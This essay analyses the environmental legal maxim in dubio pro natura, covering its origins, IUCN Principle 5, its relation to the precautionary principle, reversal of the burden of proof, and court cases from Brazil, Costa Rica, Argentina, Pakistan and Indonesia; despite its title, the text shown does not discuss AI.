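# In dubio pro natura as a model for precaution in AI regulation

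## What the maxim says and where it comes from

*In dubio pro natura* is a legal maxim, Latin for "when in doubt, favour nature". A judge or official who follows it resolves doubt in favour of protecting the environment. Courts and lawmakers use it mainly in Latin America, where it entered legal argument in the mid-1990s.

Suppose a developer asks a town council for permission to pave a meadow that floods every winter and is dry by May. A local rule forbids building on "wetland" but does not define the word, and both the dictionary and the record of the original debate support either reading. Councillors who follow the maxim will treat the meadow as wetland and refuse, because they cannot decide between the two readings and this one protects the meadow. They need not believe that meadows always matter more than parking.

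The pattern is much older than environmental law. Under *in dubio pro reo*, a criminal court that is not certain the defendant committed the offence decides in the defendant's favour. Human rights law has a similar principle, *pro persona*, also called *pro homine*. *In Doubt, Favour Nature?*, Stoppani's 2026 essay on treaty interpretation, quotes a judge of the European Court of Human Rights who takes it to mean preferring the reading "more favourable to the right and its holder". Another rule, *in dubio mitius*, favours states. If a treaty clause could impose a heavier or a lighter duty, the interpreter chooses the lighter, but only after every other method of reading the clause has failed.

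Each of these rules settles in advance who benefits from doubt. American judges use several more. Under the rule of lenity, they read an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favour. Other rules favour Native Americans in disputes over federal Indian law, or the party to a contract who did not draft it. In *An Ecological Theory of Statutory Interpretation*, Bryner (2018) argues that many such rules protect vulnerable and poorly represented interests from irreversible harm. They also push legislators to write clearly, since a legislature that wants the harsher result has to spell it out. Bryner thinks environmental interests qualify on the same grounds, because future generations cannot vote and extinction is irreversible, but concedes that an environmental rule of this kind would probably leave the outcome of most cases unchanged.

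*In dubio* rules can conflict. If a river treaty leaves unclear how much water an upstream state must let through, *in dubio mitius* favours the smaller amount and *in dubio pro natura* the larger. Neither maxim indicates which takes priority.

### Principle 5

Stoppani finds only one explicit formulation of the maxim at the international level, Principle 5 of a declaration on the environmental rule of law. The declaration came out of a congress of the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN, 2016), whose members include governments and private bodies.

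Principle 5 has two sentences. The first applies "in cases of doubt", without specifying what the doubt must be about. It could concern the meaning of a word in a statute, or whether a dam will dry up a well. Courts, administrative agencies "and other decision-makers", a group broad enough to include a minister or a town council, must resolve all matters before them in the way "most likely to favour the protection and conservation of the environment". "Most likely" is a sensible qualification, because someone in doubt about the facts can only estimate which decision will protect the environment. They must also prefer the alternatives that do the least environmental harm. This only ranks the available options, so an official can comply with it and still approve something damaging if every other option is worse.

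The second sentence prohibits actions whose "potential adverse impacts" on nature are out of proportion to their benefits. Unlike the first sentence, it takes benefits into account and does not make doubt a condition, although the word "potential" includes harms that may never happen. Lawyers call this kind of requirement proportionality, meaning that the disadvantages of a measure or activity must not be excessive in relation to what it achieves. The requirement rules out projects that bring a small gain and do great ecological harm. By implication, it also allows some harm when the gain is large enough.

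The drafters did not explain how the two sentences fit together. A factory that would employ half a town but might poison a lake seems to be prohibited by the first sentence but could be allowed under the second. Perhaps the most workable reading is that the first sentence decides close cases, while the second sets a limit that applies even when there is no doubt.

Principle 5 is not legally binding, although both sentences use the word "shall". According to the Declaration's closing note, the first IUCN World Congress on Environmental Law adopted the text in Rio de Janeiro in April 2016, with the UN Environment Programme, the Organization of American States and the International Association of Judges among its organisers. The steering committee of IUCN's commission on environmental law finalised it on 12 February 2017. The text is not "a formally negotiated outcome", according to the same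 note, and does not necessarily reflect the views of any state at the congress or any member of the committee. The legal database ECOLEX lists IUCN's *World Declaration on the Environmental Rule of Law* (2016) as soft law, the usual term for non-binding declarations and guidelines that courts and lawmakers may draw on.

### The first uses

The maxim is about twenty years older than the Declaration. Baldin, in *Il costituzionalismo ambientale in un’ottica multilivello*, credits it to Luiz Fernando Coelho, a Brazilian philosopher of law who used the phrase in 1994 at a meeting on judges and the environment. Coelho wanted common rules for interpreting environmental statutes, filling their gaps and applying them, and he proposed the maxim as the main criterion for all these tasks. He wanted to base this approach on a new kind of natural law inspired by deep ecology, a philosophy that values nature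 for its own sake.

A year later the Constitutional Chamber of Costa Rica's Supreme Court used the same Latin phrase to address scientific uncertainty, whereas Coelho had been concerned with unclear statutes. Explaining what precaution means, the judges reasoned that precaution and prevention must be the dominant principles if a country is to minimize environmental degradation, and that this creates the need for a principle of *in dubio pro natura*. They held that a court can extract this principle by analogy from other branches of law. Baldin takes the analogy to be with *in dubio pro reo*.

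The phrase came before the International Court of Justice in *Case Concerning the Gabcikovo-Nagymaros Project (Hungary / Slovakia)* (1997). Hungary and Czechoslovakia had agreed in a 1977 treaty to build a system of dams and locks on the Danube. In 1989 Hungary stopped work on its share, citing ecological dangers, and later pleaded a state of necessity. Necessity excuses a state for breaking an obligation only when nothing else will save an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. The majority rejected the plea, finding that Hungary had not sufficiently established the perils in 1989 and that they were not imminent.

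Herczegh (1997), in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Herczegh*, considered the main sites one at a time. He saw no real doubt about Nagymaros, where a dam would erode the riverbed downstream. More than 500 wells there supplied about two-thirds of Budapest's drinking water. The city would certainly lose water, though nobody could say how much or how soon. Dunakiliti was a harder case because the danger its planned 60-square-kilometre reservoir posed to the aquifer under the surrounding land lay in the more distant future. Herczegh therefore compared what each side stood to lose. Czechoslovakia's interests were financial and "theoretically easy to compensate", whereas Hungary faced a "difficult and uncertain struggle" against damage to its environment. He then stated the maxim, "in dubio pro natura", as a sentence of its own, without citing any authority or arguing further.

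The maxim did little for Hungary. Even in the dissent, the state of necessity at Dunakiliti remained "debatable", and the circumstances only mitigated Hungary's responsibility. The comparison just before the Latin is more durable. Money can correct a court's error against the party with a financial interest, but it may not be able to correct an error against the aquifer.

The maxim spread unevenly across Latin America. Cafferatta (2023) surveys the region by country in *Comentario sobre el Principio de Estrasburgo no. 32 (iii)*. Colombia's Constitutional Court treated the maxim as a counterpart of precaution in 2003 and as a guide to unclear legal rules in 2015. Ecuador wrote a version for unclear environmental legislation into its 2008 constitution. Brazil's Superior Tribunal de Justiça (STJ), the highest court for non-constitutional federal law, first invoked the maxim in 2009. The supreme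 courts of Mexico and Argentina followed in 2018 and 2019, both in cases about building on wetlands.

### Precaution, and two kinds of doubt

The Costa Rican judges were explaining the precautionary principle in 1995. Its standard formulation is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at the UN's 1992 conference on environment and development. Under Principle 15, where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. States are to apply this approach widely, according to their capabilities.

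Principle 15 is more qualified than Principle 5. The threatened damage has to be serious or irreversible, the measures have to be cost-effective, and a poor country may do less than a rich one. Its main effect is to stop governments from using scientific uncertainty as an excuse for waiting. Principle 5 has no threshold of harm, applies to doubt of any kind, and directs decision-makers to resolve that doubt in favour of nature.

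Some lawyers nevertheless regard the maxim and precaution as one principle. Costa Rica's 1998 biodiversity statute gives both names to a single criterion. Vargas-Chaves, Cumbe-Figueroa and Marulanda (2024) describe a transition from precaution to the maxim as the approach for cases where science cannot yet establish the risks of an activity or product, which makes the maxim a successor with much the same function. Others want to separate them. Baldin presents the maxim as a principle in its own right. Although the maxim is supposed to be about law, Baldin also applies it to questions of fact, including the assessment of evidence and even a possible reversal of the burden of proof (the duty to prove a disputed fact, which decides who loses if the fact stays unproved).

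Stoppani makes the sharpest distinction, applying precaution to scientific uncertainty and the maxim to legal uncertainty. On this account, legal doubt takes four forms, all of which could arise in the meadow example. A word may be ambiguous, as "wetland" is. The reach of a rule may be unclear, for instance if the council cannot tell whether the ban applies to plots this small. Two rules may conflict, such as the wetland ban and a housing law that obliges the council to approve car parks. Or the rule may have a gap because its drafters mentioned buildings but overlooked paving. Factual doubt is uncertainty about whether an activity causes harm, how much, or how likely it is. If nobody knows whether paving the meadow will flood the houses downhill, interpreting the rule will not resolve that doubt.

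Stoppani's division does not describe well how judges have used the maxim. She treats Herczegh's dissent as the earliest explicit international reference to it, but Herczegh's doubt was about an aquifer. According to Cafferatta, Mexico's Supreme Court declared in 2018 that the maxim applies to scientific uncertainty and is also a general mandate for interpreting environmental law. Stoppani reads Principle 5 as confirming that the maxim is a rule of interpretation, but she quotes only its first sentence. The second prohibits certain actions outright, which a rule of interpretation does not do. She acknowledges that the boundary blurs in practice and cites an Indonesian case, *PT Kallista Alam*, in which uncertainty about causation made both principles relevant.

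Costa Rica's own judges have also moved away from equating the maxim with the precautionary principle. Olivares and Lucero (2018), in *Contenido y desarrollo del principio in dubio pro natura*, find that the Constitutional Chamber began invoking the maxim to act against dangers less grave than Principle 15 requires. By August 2017, they argue, it was treating the maxim as independent of precaution. Their example is a fishing boat that lost its exemption from fuel charges after being caught working inside a wildlife refuge. The judges held that the maxim required immediate action. But the passage that Olivares and Lucero quote contains no doubt about the law or the facts, so if this counts as an application of the maxim, doubt is no longer a condition for applying it.

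The distinction between legal and factual doubt is still useful for sorting cases. A legislature can resolve legal doubt quickly by amending the text, but factual doubt remains until someone produces evidence, even if a court has already ruled.

### Does the maxim bind states?

Customary international law can bind a state to a rule it never signed. For a general custom to exist, state practice must be widespread, representative and consistent, and states must believe that the law requires it (*opinio juris*). A regional custom can arise from the practice of a smaller group of states.

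The case for regional custom comes mainly from *The In Dubio Pro Natura Principle*, a joint article by the Italian scholars De Vido and Baldin (2022). By Stoppani's account, they rely on constitutional and judicial practice in Ecuador, Costa Rica, Mexico and Colombia, and conclude that a regional custom may be emerging. At the global level, they argue instead that the maxim can qualify as a general principle of international law *de jure condendo*, meaning as the law ought to develop.

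Stoppani does not think in dubio pro natura has become general custom. Outside Latin America, she finds significant practice only in Indonesia and Pakistan. The IUCN Declaration cannot make up for this lack of practice because no state negotiated it, but it could help a custom form if national courts keep citing it. Even the precautionary principle, which has far more practice behind it, is still regarded by most scholars as a custom in the making, according to Baldin.

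Inconsistent use of the maxim weakens the regional claim. Colombia's Constitutional Court has applied it to factual doubt in one case and legal doubt in another, Ecuador's constitution applies it only to legal doubt, and Costa Rica's statute applies it to factual doubt. These are two smaller bodies of practice under the same name, although they look like a single one when counted together.

More support may be coming from the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which recognised rights of nature in an advisory opinion of May 2025. In *Climate Change and the Environment at the Inter-American Court of Human Rights* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), Judge Nancy Hernández López explains that the court read those rights through the "pro natura and pro persona principles" together. That is close to the maxim, though her account does not mention doubt. An international court's opinion is also not itself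 state practice.

A judge may be able to apply the maxim to a treaty without showing that it is customary law. Under Article 31 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, an interpreter reads a treaty's terms in their context and in the light of its object and purpose. Stoppani argues that this rule allows a judge to use the maxim to help resolve any remaining doubt, within the limits of the text. The maxim fits the Convention on Biological Diversity fairly easily, because conservation is that treaty's fundamental goal. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea is a harder case, because the states that negotiated it cared as much about using their own waters as about conservation.

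## Doubt about what a law means

A judge interpreting a law uses the maxim only when two readings are still plausible after the usual methods of interpretation, and then adopts the more protective one. The judge first considers the ordinary meaning of the words, then the neighbouring provisions, the purpose of the law and perhaps the record of its drafting. If only one plausible reading remains, the judge has to adopt it, even if it is bad for the environment. Suppose the council in the meadow example finds a definition elsewhere in its rules under which a wetland must be wet all year. The meadow is dry by May, so the developer may pave it and the maxim makes no difference.

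Stoppani insists on this order and treats the maxim as a supplementary aid for whatever doubt remains. Antonio Herman Benjamin, an STJ justice who wrote many of the court's environmental judgments, gives a looser version in *Hermenêutica do novo Código Florestal*, an essay on how to read Brazil's 2012 Forest Code. He does not say that every other method has to fail first. He says a judge may not invent anything that the provision or the legal system does not state or imply, but where several meanings are possible, the judge must choose the one that best secures essential ecological processes and biodiversity. Specifying what the chosen reading should protect helps when each reading would benefit some part of the environment, as when a clause about dams could favour either clean energy or migrating fish.

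The name of Brazil's Forest Code made the code's scope unclear, one of the four forms of legal doubt, because it suggests that the code protects only forests. Benjamin reports that the STJ has extended the code to other native vegetation, including grassland that a layperson would take for ordinary pasture. He adds that it is a mistake for a judge to ask an expert witness whether a plot counts as "forest". The expert can identify the plants, but which plants the statute protects is a question of law.

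A 2009 case concerned a gap in the statute on public civil actions, the suits that prosecutors bring on behalf of the public. The statute sets no deadline for suing, and the defendants, who had illegally taken timber from indigenous land, wanted the STJ to borrow a five-year limit from another statute. According to *Proteção ambiental e futuras gerações* (Maciel and Souza, 2019), Justice Eliana Calmon held that no limit applied, because the right to have environmental damage repaired is fundamental whether or not a text says so. In dubio pro natura would have produced the same result. Stoppani points out that drafters sometimes leave a gap deliberately, so a judge who fills it may be overriding their choice.

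### The word "or" in Brazilian law

The STJ's judgment in REsp 1.198.727/MG depended on an ambiguous word. Prosecutors in the state of Minas Gerais had sued a man for clearing native savanna (*cerrado*) without a permit. The lower courts found the damage proved and ordered him to restore the land, but refused to award damages as well. Maciel and Souza explain that the state court thought he owed money only for harm that restoration could not undo, and that any punishment was a matter for the administrative authorities. The STJ's Second Panel unanimously disagreed on 14 August 2012, in an opinion by Benjamin published on 9 May 2013.

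The statutes were unclear about whether a court could order a polluter both to restore the environment and to pay compensation. Under the 1985 statute on public civil actions, a suit may seek a money judgment "or" an order to do or refrain from doing something. The 1981 statute on environmental policy is inconsistent. In a short commentary on the case, Maciel, Vieira and colleagues quote one article that requires polluters to restore "and/or" compensate and another that requires them to compensate "or" repair. Prosecutors can ask for both remedies in one suit if "or" means either or both, but have to choose if it means only one.

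Benjamin allowed both orders because restoration rarely makes up for the whole loss. Newly planted savanna needs years to recover, and the public goes without it in the meantime. Some damage may remain after the work is finished. He had set out this reasoning in a similar case in 2010, which Maciel and Souza also describe. Damages cover non-material harm to the community and the losses suffered until full recovery, and the offender's illegal profits should also go back to the public. If restoration is immediate and complete, the offender normally owes no damages. Combining the two orders does not punish anyone twice, since neither is a penalty.

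The STJ later adopted this point in *Súmula n. 629* (2018). A súmula is a one-sentence statement of settled case law, and this one allows courts in environmental cases to combine an order to act or refrain from acting with an order to pay damages. The súmula does not mention the maxim, and the eleven precedents listed under it do not include REsp 1.198.727/MG. However, one of them, a 2017 judgment also by Benjamin, quotes that case at length and names the maxim in its headnote.

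In 2005, the STJ read "or" in the 1985 statute as "and" without invoking the maxim. That decision, REsp 605.323/MG, is the oldest precedent on the list. The court reasoned that the constitution and the environmental statutes require full repair, and that a public civil action that could not deliver this would be unfit for its purpose. It also relied on a provision of the consumer code that admits every kind of action capable of giving effective protection, and noted that separate suits over the same facts could end in contradictory judgments. The court made these ordinary arguments from purpose and context four years before it first invoked the maxim.

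So by 2012 there was little doubt left for the maxim to resolve. On Stoppani's account, the judges should not have turned to it at all. Benjamin used it as an additional reason and as a general instruction for later cases. When environmental rules are unclear or otherwise badly drafted, he said, courts should interpret them and fill their gaps in favour of nature. He tied this to a provision in Brazil's general law on legislation that requires judges to serve the social ends of a statute and the common good. Calmon repeated the instruction in 2013, in a case about unsafe water and badly kept zoo animals at a public leisure foundation. The lower court in that case had also taken "or" to mean that prosecutors must choose.

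The 2012 judgment held only that, in principle, a court may combine the two orders. It sent the case back to Minas Gerais to determine whether there was any compensable damage and, if so, how much. Calmon's judgment, STJ's *REsp 1269494*, ends with the same instruction.

### Ecuador's constitutional rule

Brazilian judges derived the maxim from general provisions, but Ecuador's 2008 constitution states it expressly. When the scope of a legal provision on environmental matters is in doubt, Article 395(4) requires those applying it to choose the sense most favourable to protecting nature. Article 396 requires the state to take protective measures when the environmental impact of an act or omission is in doubt, even without scientific evidence of damage. The two articles separate legal from factual doubt more clearly than Principle 5 does.

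The wording of Article 395(4) also limits its use. It presupposes a provision whose scope is in doubt, so it suits an unclear rule better than the absence of a rule. The provision must also concern the environment, which can itself be doubtful. Prosecutors can use Brazil's 1985 statute, for example, to protect consumers and historic buildings as well as savanna. A judge applying a rule like Ecuador's would first have to decide whether such a statute is environmental legislation. If it is only partly environmental, "or" might mean "and" in a suit about a forest but not in one about faulty cars. The STJ's 2005 reasoning avoids this inconsistency because most of it applies to every suit under the statute.

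### Treaties

An international tribunal has no such article and would have to apply the maxim through the Vienna Convention. Stoppani's model is human rights law, where Article 31 has accommodated the *pro homine* principle. The argument there is that a treaty meant to protect rights should be read in a way that makes them effective. An interpreter can read the doubtful clauses of an environmental treaty in the same way, but effectiveness does not require the widest possible reading. If a treaty obliges states to "monitor" a fishery, the maxim might support requiring annual surveys rather than a single one, but it could not justify reading "monitor" as a ban on fishing.

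Article 32 offers a narrower route. It lets an interpreter consult supplementary material, especially the record of a treaty's preparation, to confirm a meaning or to settle one that Article 31 leaves ambiguous. Stoppani notes that soft law counts as preparatory material only if it played a significant part in the drafting. The IUCN Declaration dates from 2016, so it cannot be preparatory material for the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity or the 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea.

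The last consideration is the purpose of each treaty. The biodiversity convention has three aims: conserving biological diversity, using it sustainably, and sharing the benefits fairly. Taking the protective reading of a doubtful clause on use serves the treaty as a whole, not just conservation, because the convention defines sustainable use to exclude any use that leads to long-term decline, and its preamble recognises that biodiversity has intrinsic value. The maxim is less helpful on benefit-sharing, because a dispute about how to divide the income from a plant-based drug may have no answer that is better for nature.

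Under the law of the sea, the protective reading can work against one of the convention's own purposes, which is to let states use their own waters. States included conservation in the convention because shipping, fishing and other activities under it damage the sea. Stoppani points to a newer agreement on biodiversity beyond national jurisdiction, in force since January 2026, which refers to the integrity of ecosystems. Article 31(3)(c) of the Vienna Convention requires an interpreter to take account of other relevant rules that apply between the parties, so the new agreement could influence how tribunals read the law of the sea convention. It would probably help least near the coasts, where states guard their interests most closely and help is most needed, because it concerns the high seas and the deep seabed. A state that has not joined the agreement can also object that it does not apply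 between the parties.

### Predictability

Even within a single country, a preference for one side can make law harder to predict. In *Proteção ambiental, neoconstitucionalismo e anarquia metodológica*, Silva (2026) complains of "methodological anarchy" in Brazilian courts, a phrase from the constitutional scholar Daniel Sarmento. Silva argues that judges invoke broad environmental principles without explaining how they weigh them against other interests, and that similar facts can lead to different results. Silva mainly criticizes how courts use precaution, prevention and sustainable development, but the complaint applies easily to in dubio pro natura too.

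In one respect the maxim is more predictable than those principles, because everyone knows in advance which side it favours. A mining company that finds two plausible readings of a clause can plan for the stricter one, but it cannot know whether a judge will also find two. A judge who wants a particular outcome may see an ambiguity that a colleague would not, and the maxim gives that judge more reason to find one. The STJ's two public-law panels, for example, reached opposite results on moral damages for environmental harm, one relying on the maxim and the other reasoning that only individuals feel pain.

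The strict order of interpretation is a partial remedy, since the judge must show why words, context and purpose did not settle the matter. Silva likewise wants courts to combine constitutional principles with traditional methods and to state their reasons. A súmula gives more certainty but can take a long time. Súmula 629 came thirteen years after the STJ's first judgment on the word "or", and lower courts were still refusing to combine the two orders in the meantime.

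### Judicial activism

Critics of activism object that judges are making policy voters never approved. Benjamin answers that Brazilian judges do not create duties to protect the environment, because those duties come from statutes the legislature has passed. He says the country has no need of activist judges, since "the activism is in the law and the constitutional text". Lima uses this answer as an epigraph in a study that defends the maxim as the best fit with Brazil's constitution.

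This is a good defence of REsp 1.198.727/MG. The duties to restore and to compensate were both in the statutes, and the court decided only that one did not exclude the other. The defence is weaker for the 2009 timber case, where no statute allowed claims to last for ever. Benjamin's limit on judicial invention does not help much there either, because he lets judges use whatever is implicit in the whole legal system, which could be a great deal when the constitution has a chapter on the environment. Machado and Silva (2018), in *Tutela ambiental na jurisprudência do Superior Tribunal de Justiça*, argue that the STJ needs a theory of judicial decision for cases where environmental legislation has gaps.

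Others think the maxim restrains judges. *Estado socio-ambiental de derecho y o constitucionalismo garantista* presents it as a check on judicial activism against the environment. A court might leave an illegal building standing because it is already there, or refuse an injunction because stopping work would hurt the developer. Under the maxim, a judge who sets environmental protection aside for such reasons has to justify it. This constrains judges only when they rule against the environment.

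Bryner defended interpretive presumptions by arguing that a legislature that dislikes the result can write a clearer law. Benjamin's essay places the maxim alongside a principle of non-regression, under which the law should not reduce existing environmental protection. If judges in Brazil resolve doubt in favour of nature and then treat the result as a minimum, legislators may find it hard to reverse them. The activism objection is stronger against this combination than against the maxim alone.

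### Criminal defendants

In a criminal trial, the maxim can conflict with *in dubio pro reo*, which resolves doubt in the defendant's favor. If a statute punishes damage to a "forest" and the defendant cleared scrub, the verdict may depend on whether "forest" includes scrub. The narrower reading should prevail, because people need fair warning of what the state will punish. Benjamin seems to accept this, since he treats the distinction between forest and other vegetation as generally irrelevant under the Forest Code but mentions criminal law as an exception. Civil courts can still read the same word broadly when they order the defendant to restore the land, because restoration is not a punishment.

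Some cases are harder to classify. Ashari (2026), in *Ketegangan antara In Dubio Pro Reo dan In Dubio Pro Natura*, studies a Jakarta court's judgment against Harvey Moeis in a corruption case about the Indonesian tin trade. Corruption law required proof of loss to the state, and prosecutors included the environmental damage from mining in that loss. Their expert's monetary estimate covered ecological harm, lost economic value and the cost of restoration. Others disputed its assumptions and accuracy, but the judges accepted it as proof. The estimate then affected how much Moeis had to pay back.

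*In dubio pro reo* would have favoured a lower figure to protect the defendant, and *in dubio pro natura* a higher one to protect nature. The judges did not have to choose, because they treated the expert's evidence as certain. Ashari concludes that *in dubio pro reo* continued to dominate while *in dubio pro natura* could not operate. The second claim is convincing, but the first is doubtful, because accepting a disputed estimate at full value did not help the defendant. It may not have helped the environment much either, since Ashari finds that the payment was meant to compensate the state for its loss and had no direct link to restoring the mined land.

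## Doubt about the facts and who must prove them

Someone has to decide whether to build a dam even when nobody knows whether it will dry up a well. A rule for such decisions has to specify what kinds of harm it covers, how much evidence of harm triggers it, and what the decision-maker must then do.

### Costa Rica's rule

The Costa Rican ruling of 1995, vote 5893-95, specified none of this. Olivares and Lucero read it as a general clause of protection. An official could not have learned from it when to refuse a permit.

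Costa Rica's Legislative Assembly was more precise in 1998. Article 11 of its *Ley de Biodiversidad*, the biodiversity statute that equates the maxim with precaution, applies when there is a danger or threat of grave or imminent damage to biodiversity or to the knowledge associated with it. It sets no minimum of evidence. When it applies, officials must take effective protective measures without waiting for scientific certainty, as under Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, but they do not have to refuse the project if a smaller quota or a closed season would be effective. The English translation, *Law No. 7788 of April 30, 1998, on Biodiversity* (1998), leaves out the Latin and has only "precautionary criterion".

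Article 11 departs from Principle 15 in two ways. It replaces "irreversible" with "imminent", so a small loss counts if it is about to happen, but a slow, permanent loss counts only if it is grave. It also drops the condition that measures be cost-effective.

A separate provision, Article 109, requires anyone who applies for a permit or is accused of environmental damage to prove the absence of "unpermitted" pollution, degradation or other effects. An applicant therefore does not have to show that a project is harmless, only that its effects stay within what the law allows.

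In April 2017 the Constitutional Chamber demanded much more. In a ruling that Olivares and Lucero quote, it held that the administration must be certain that an activity will not affect the environment "under any circumstances", and must refuse authorisation or stop the activity at once if it has doubts. Taken literally, this would block almost every activity, because nobody can prove, for example, that a quarry will do no harm in any circumstances. The ruling requires officials to wait for certainty of safety, whereas Article 11, which shares its Latin name, requires them not to wait for certainty of harm.

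### The burden of proof in Brazil

In a civil suit, the plaintiff usually has the burden of proof and so loses if the evidence is inconclusive. The STJ's *Súmula n. 618* (2018) reverses this burden in actions over environmental degradation. The súmula is based on twelve precedents.

In that precedent, REsp 883.656/RS, prosecutors in Rio Grande do Sul sued the oil company Petrobras and a refinery, REFAP, over serious mercury contamination, and asked for compensation, repair and preventive measures. Under Brazilian law, the prosecutors already did not have to prove fault. The trial judge also reversed the burden of proof on other elements of liability. REFAP appealed, arguing that the power to reverse the burden comes from the consumer code, which protects consumers and weak litigants, and that public prosecutors are neither.

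The STJ's Second Panel unanimously rejected the appeal in March 2010. Benjamin, who wrote the opinion, held that the consumer code's rule is procedural and extends to every public civil action. He considered the weakness of the people exposed to the mercury, rather than that of the prosecutors representing them. He also argued that the party best able to produce evidence should have to do so, particularly where victims face industrial secrecy, specialised knowledge and complicated chains of causation. He then presented the reversal of the burden of proof as following from in dubio pro natura. As in the savanna case, REsp 1.198.727/MG, his other reasons were enough to reach the same result without the maxim.

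The panel ruled only on the burden of proof. It did not find that the refinery had polluted anything, and it declined to reconsider the lower courts' view of the evidence because the STJ does not normally re-examine facts.

Reversing the burden of proof can change who wins on the same evidence. Suppose the trial had ended with the following evidence. Sediment downstream of the refinery contains mercury. The refinery once used mercury in its instruments, but so did a factory further upstream that has since closed. Nobody sampled the river before either plant opened, and the experts cannot tell the two sources apart. If the prosecutors have the burden, they lose because they have not proved that the refinery was the source, and the public pays for any clean-up. If the burden is on the refinery, it loses and pays, because it has not proved that the mercury came from elsewhere.

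Reversing the burden of proof matters less when the evidence favours one side. Suppose the court accepts a fact as proved if it is more likely than not, and the judge puts the chance that the refinery was the source at 30 per cent. The prosecutors lose under the ordinary rule and also under the reversed rule, because the refinery can show that it was probably not the source. They would win only if the court also raised the standard of proof. Benjamin quotes a São Paulo judge, Álvaro Mirra, who proposes this. Once the plaintiff presents concrete, science-based evidence that degradation is probable, Mirra would require the defendant to prove "without a shadow of doubt" that its activity is not harmful. A refinery with a 30 per cent chance of being the source could not do this, so the higher standard would change the outcome here and in many other cases that are not close.

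Súmula 618 does not mention a standard of proof. Koerich (2019) argues that neither the súmula nor its precedents settle whether judges must reverse the burden of proof or only may. In the mercury case, Benjamin approved the reversal because the trial judge had considered it indispensable and given reasons, which suggests that reversal is discretionary, but the súmula reads more like a fixed rule. Another critique, *Súmula 618 do Superior Tribunal de Justiça*, asks when the reversal should happen and what a court should do about facts that neither side can prove. The timing affects both fairness and the result, because a company that learns of its burden at the start can commission tests, while one that learns of it only from the final judgment has already lost for lack of evidence it did not know it needed.

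The Inter-American Court of Human Rights prefers to let judges decide case by case whether to reverse the burden of proof. According to *Recurso de amparo ambiental* (Peña Chacón and González Ballar, 2025), the court's May 2025 advisory opinion requires judges to apply the rules of proof flexibly, in line with the pro natura and pro persona principles, and to look for inequality between the parties in each case. Reversing the burden is one remedy for that inequality. On this approach, a farmer suing a refinery would have a good claim to a reversal, while an environment ministry with its own laboratories would have a weaker one.

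### A wetland and an aquifer

*Majul*, the wetland case in Cafferatta's survey, reached Argentina's Supreme Court in a dispute over procedure. A company was building a neighbourhood on wetland by the Gualeguaychú river in Entre Ríos province, and a local resident, Julio Majul, sued to stop it. The company had begun clearing and raising the land before the province approved its environmental impact study, and that approval was conditional. A trial judge halted the work and ordered the company to repair the damage. The provincial high court then dismissed the suit because the neighbouring city had already brought an administrative complaint about the project.

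In July 2019 the Supreme Court set that dismissal aside and sent the case back for a new judgment. It quoted Principle 5 and added a related maxim for water, *in dubio pro aqua*. The court did not try to resolve the factual doubt about how far the earthworks would damage the wetland and its capacity to absorb floods. It objected that the provincial judges had ignored the early start and the conditional approval, when the purpose of an impact study is to inform the decision to build. The maxim helped to allow the case to continue, but the order left the final outcome to the provincial court.

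Pakistan's Supreme Court had far more evidence in *D. G. Khan Cement Company Ltd. v. Government of Punjab* (2021). In 2018 the Punjab government had banned building or expanding cement plants in a "Negative Area" of the Salt Range. D. G. Khan Cement, which wanted to expand its plant there, argued that the government had acted hastily and without a detailed study of groundwater.

The government's consultants had studied water, air, traffic, farmland, forests and mineral deposits. They found that the water table had fallen by an average of 64 feet at various locations and that shallow wells had dried up. They thought more cement production "could cause further depletion", but it was less clear how much of the existing depletion was due to cement. A separate inquiry looked into the drying of a nearby temple pond. Its interim report put the cement industry's share of groundwater extraction in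 the valley at 14 per cent, although the investigators also suspected that a cement factory uphill had disturbed the flow of water to the pond.

The company offered a rival report by its own consultants. The judges refused to "referee battles among experts" and held that a government may rely on its own experts' reasonable opinions. They noted that groundwater was only one of the grounds for the ban. The company also promised that its new plant would use "zero water" technology but produced no evidence, and the judges gave the promise no weight.

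The Supreme Court invoked the maxim in a passage quoted in The Express Tribune's *Top court renders climate justice*. The passage says that, in case of uncertainty, courts should resolve water and environmental disputes, and interpret the applicable laws, in the way "most likely to protect and conserve water resources". This adapts Principle 5 to water and covers both factual and legal doubt. The court dismissed the company's petition, and Shukla reports that the plant may not expand while the Negative Area exists. Deference to the government's experts was probably enough for that result. The maxim would have mattered more if the government had allowed the expansion and residents had sued, because deference would then have favoured the company.

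### Fires on peatland

In *PT Kallista Alam*, the case Stoppani cites, Indonesia's environment ministry sued a palm oil producer over fires on about 1,000 hectares of peatland in Aceh. In 2014 a district court ordered the company to pay roughly 366 billion rupiah in compensation and restoration costs, and the Supreme Court upheld the order the following year.

Causation was partly a question of fact and partly one of law. The fire itself may have destroyed the evidence of where it started and whether it spread from a neighbour's land. The connection the law requires between a company and a fire on its plantation is a matter of interpretation. The company might be liable only for fires it lit, also for fires it failed to prevent, or for any fire on land it controls.

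How a judge reads the law determines which facts matter. If a company is responsible for every fire on its land, it doesn't matter who started the fire, but if it is responsible only for fires it started, the court must decide whether it started this one, and the burden of proof may settle that. So a judge who uses the maxim to choose the broadest reading of the law may have no factual doubt left to resolve. A judge who uses it to settle both the law and the facts gives the environment the benefit of the doubt twice, and should at least acknowledge this, because the two steps together could make a company pay for a fire it had no part in.

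### How much doubt is enough

Almost any project raises some doubt, so the maxim needs a threshold. In the mercury case, the STJ relied on indications of serious damage that the lower court had identified. A bare accusation would not have been enough. A similar issue arose in Chile when claimants challenged the environmental regulator's handling of the Caserones copper mine. They argued that doubts about how imminent the damage was should not prevent an urgent closure. According to Olivares and Lucero, the regulator replied that the claimants were reciting principles without applying them to the case, and the environmental court rejected their requests without discussing the maxim.

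Costa Rica has the most developed answer. Its Constitutional Chamber requires the state to base environmental decisions on technical studies (the "objectification of environmental protection"). Under a formula the Chamber has repeated since 2005, officials must reject a project if the studies show that evident damage is probable (quoted in Peña Chacón, 2026, *Mejor ciencia disponible, razonabilidad y decisión pública ambiental*). If the studies leave a "reasonable doubt", officials must decide in favour of the environment, which can mean precautionary or compensatory measures. This is easier to apply than the 2017 demand for certainty, because a reasonable doubt must come from a study and can lead to conditions on a project as well as to a refusal.

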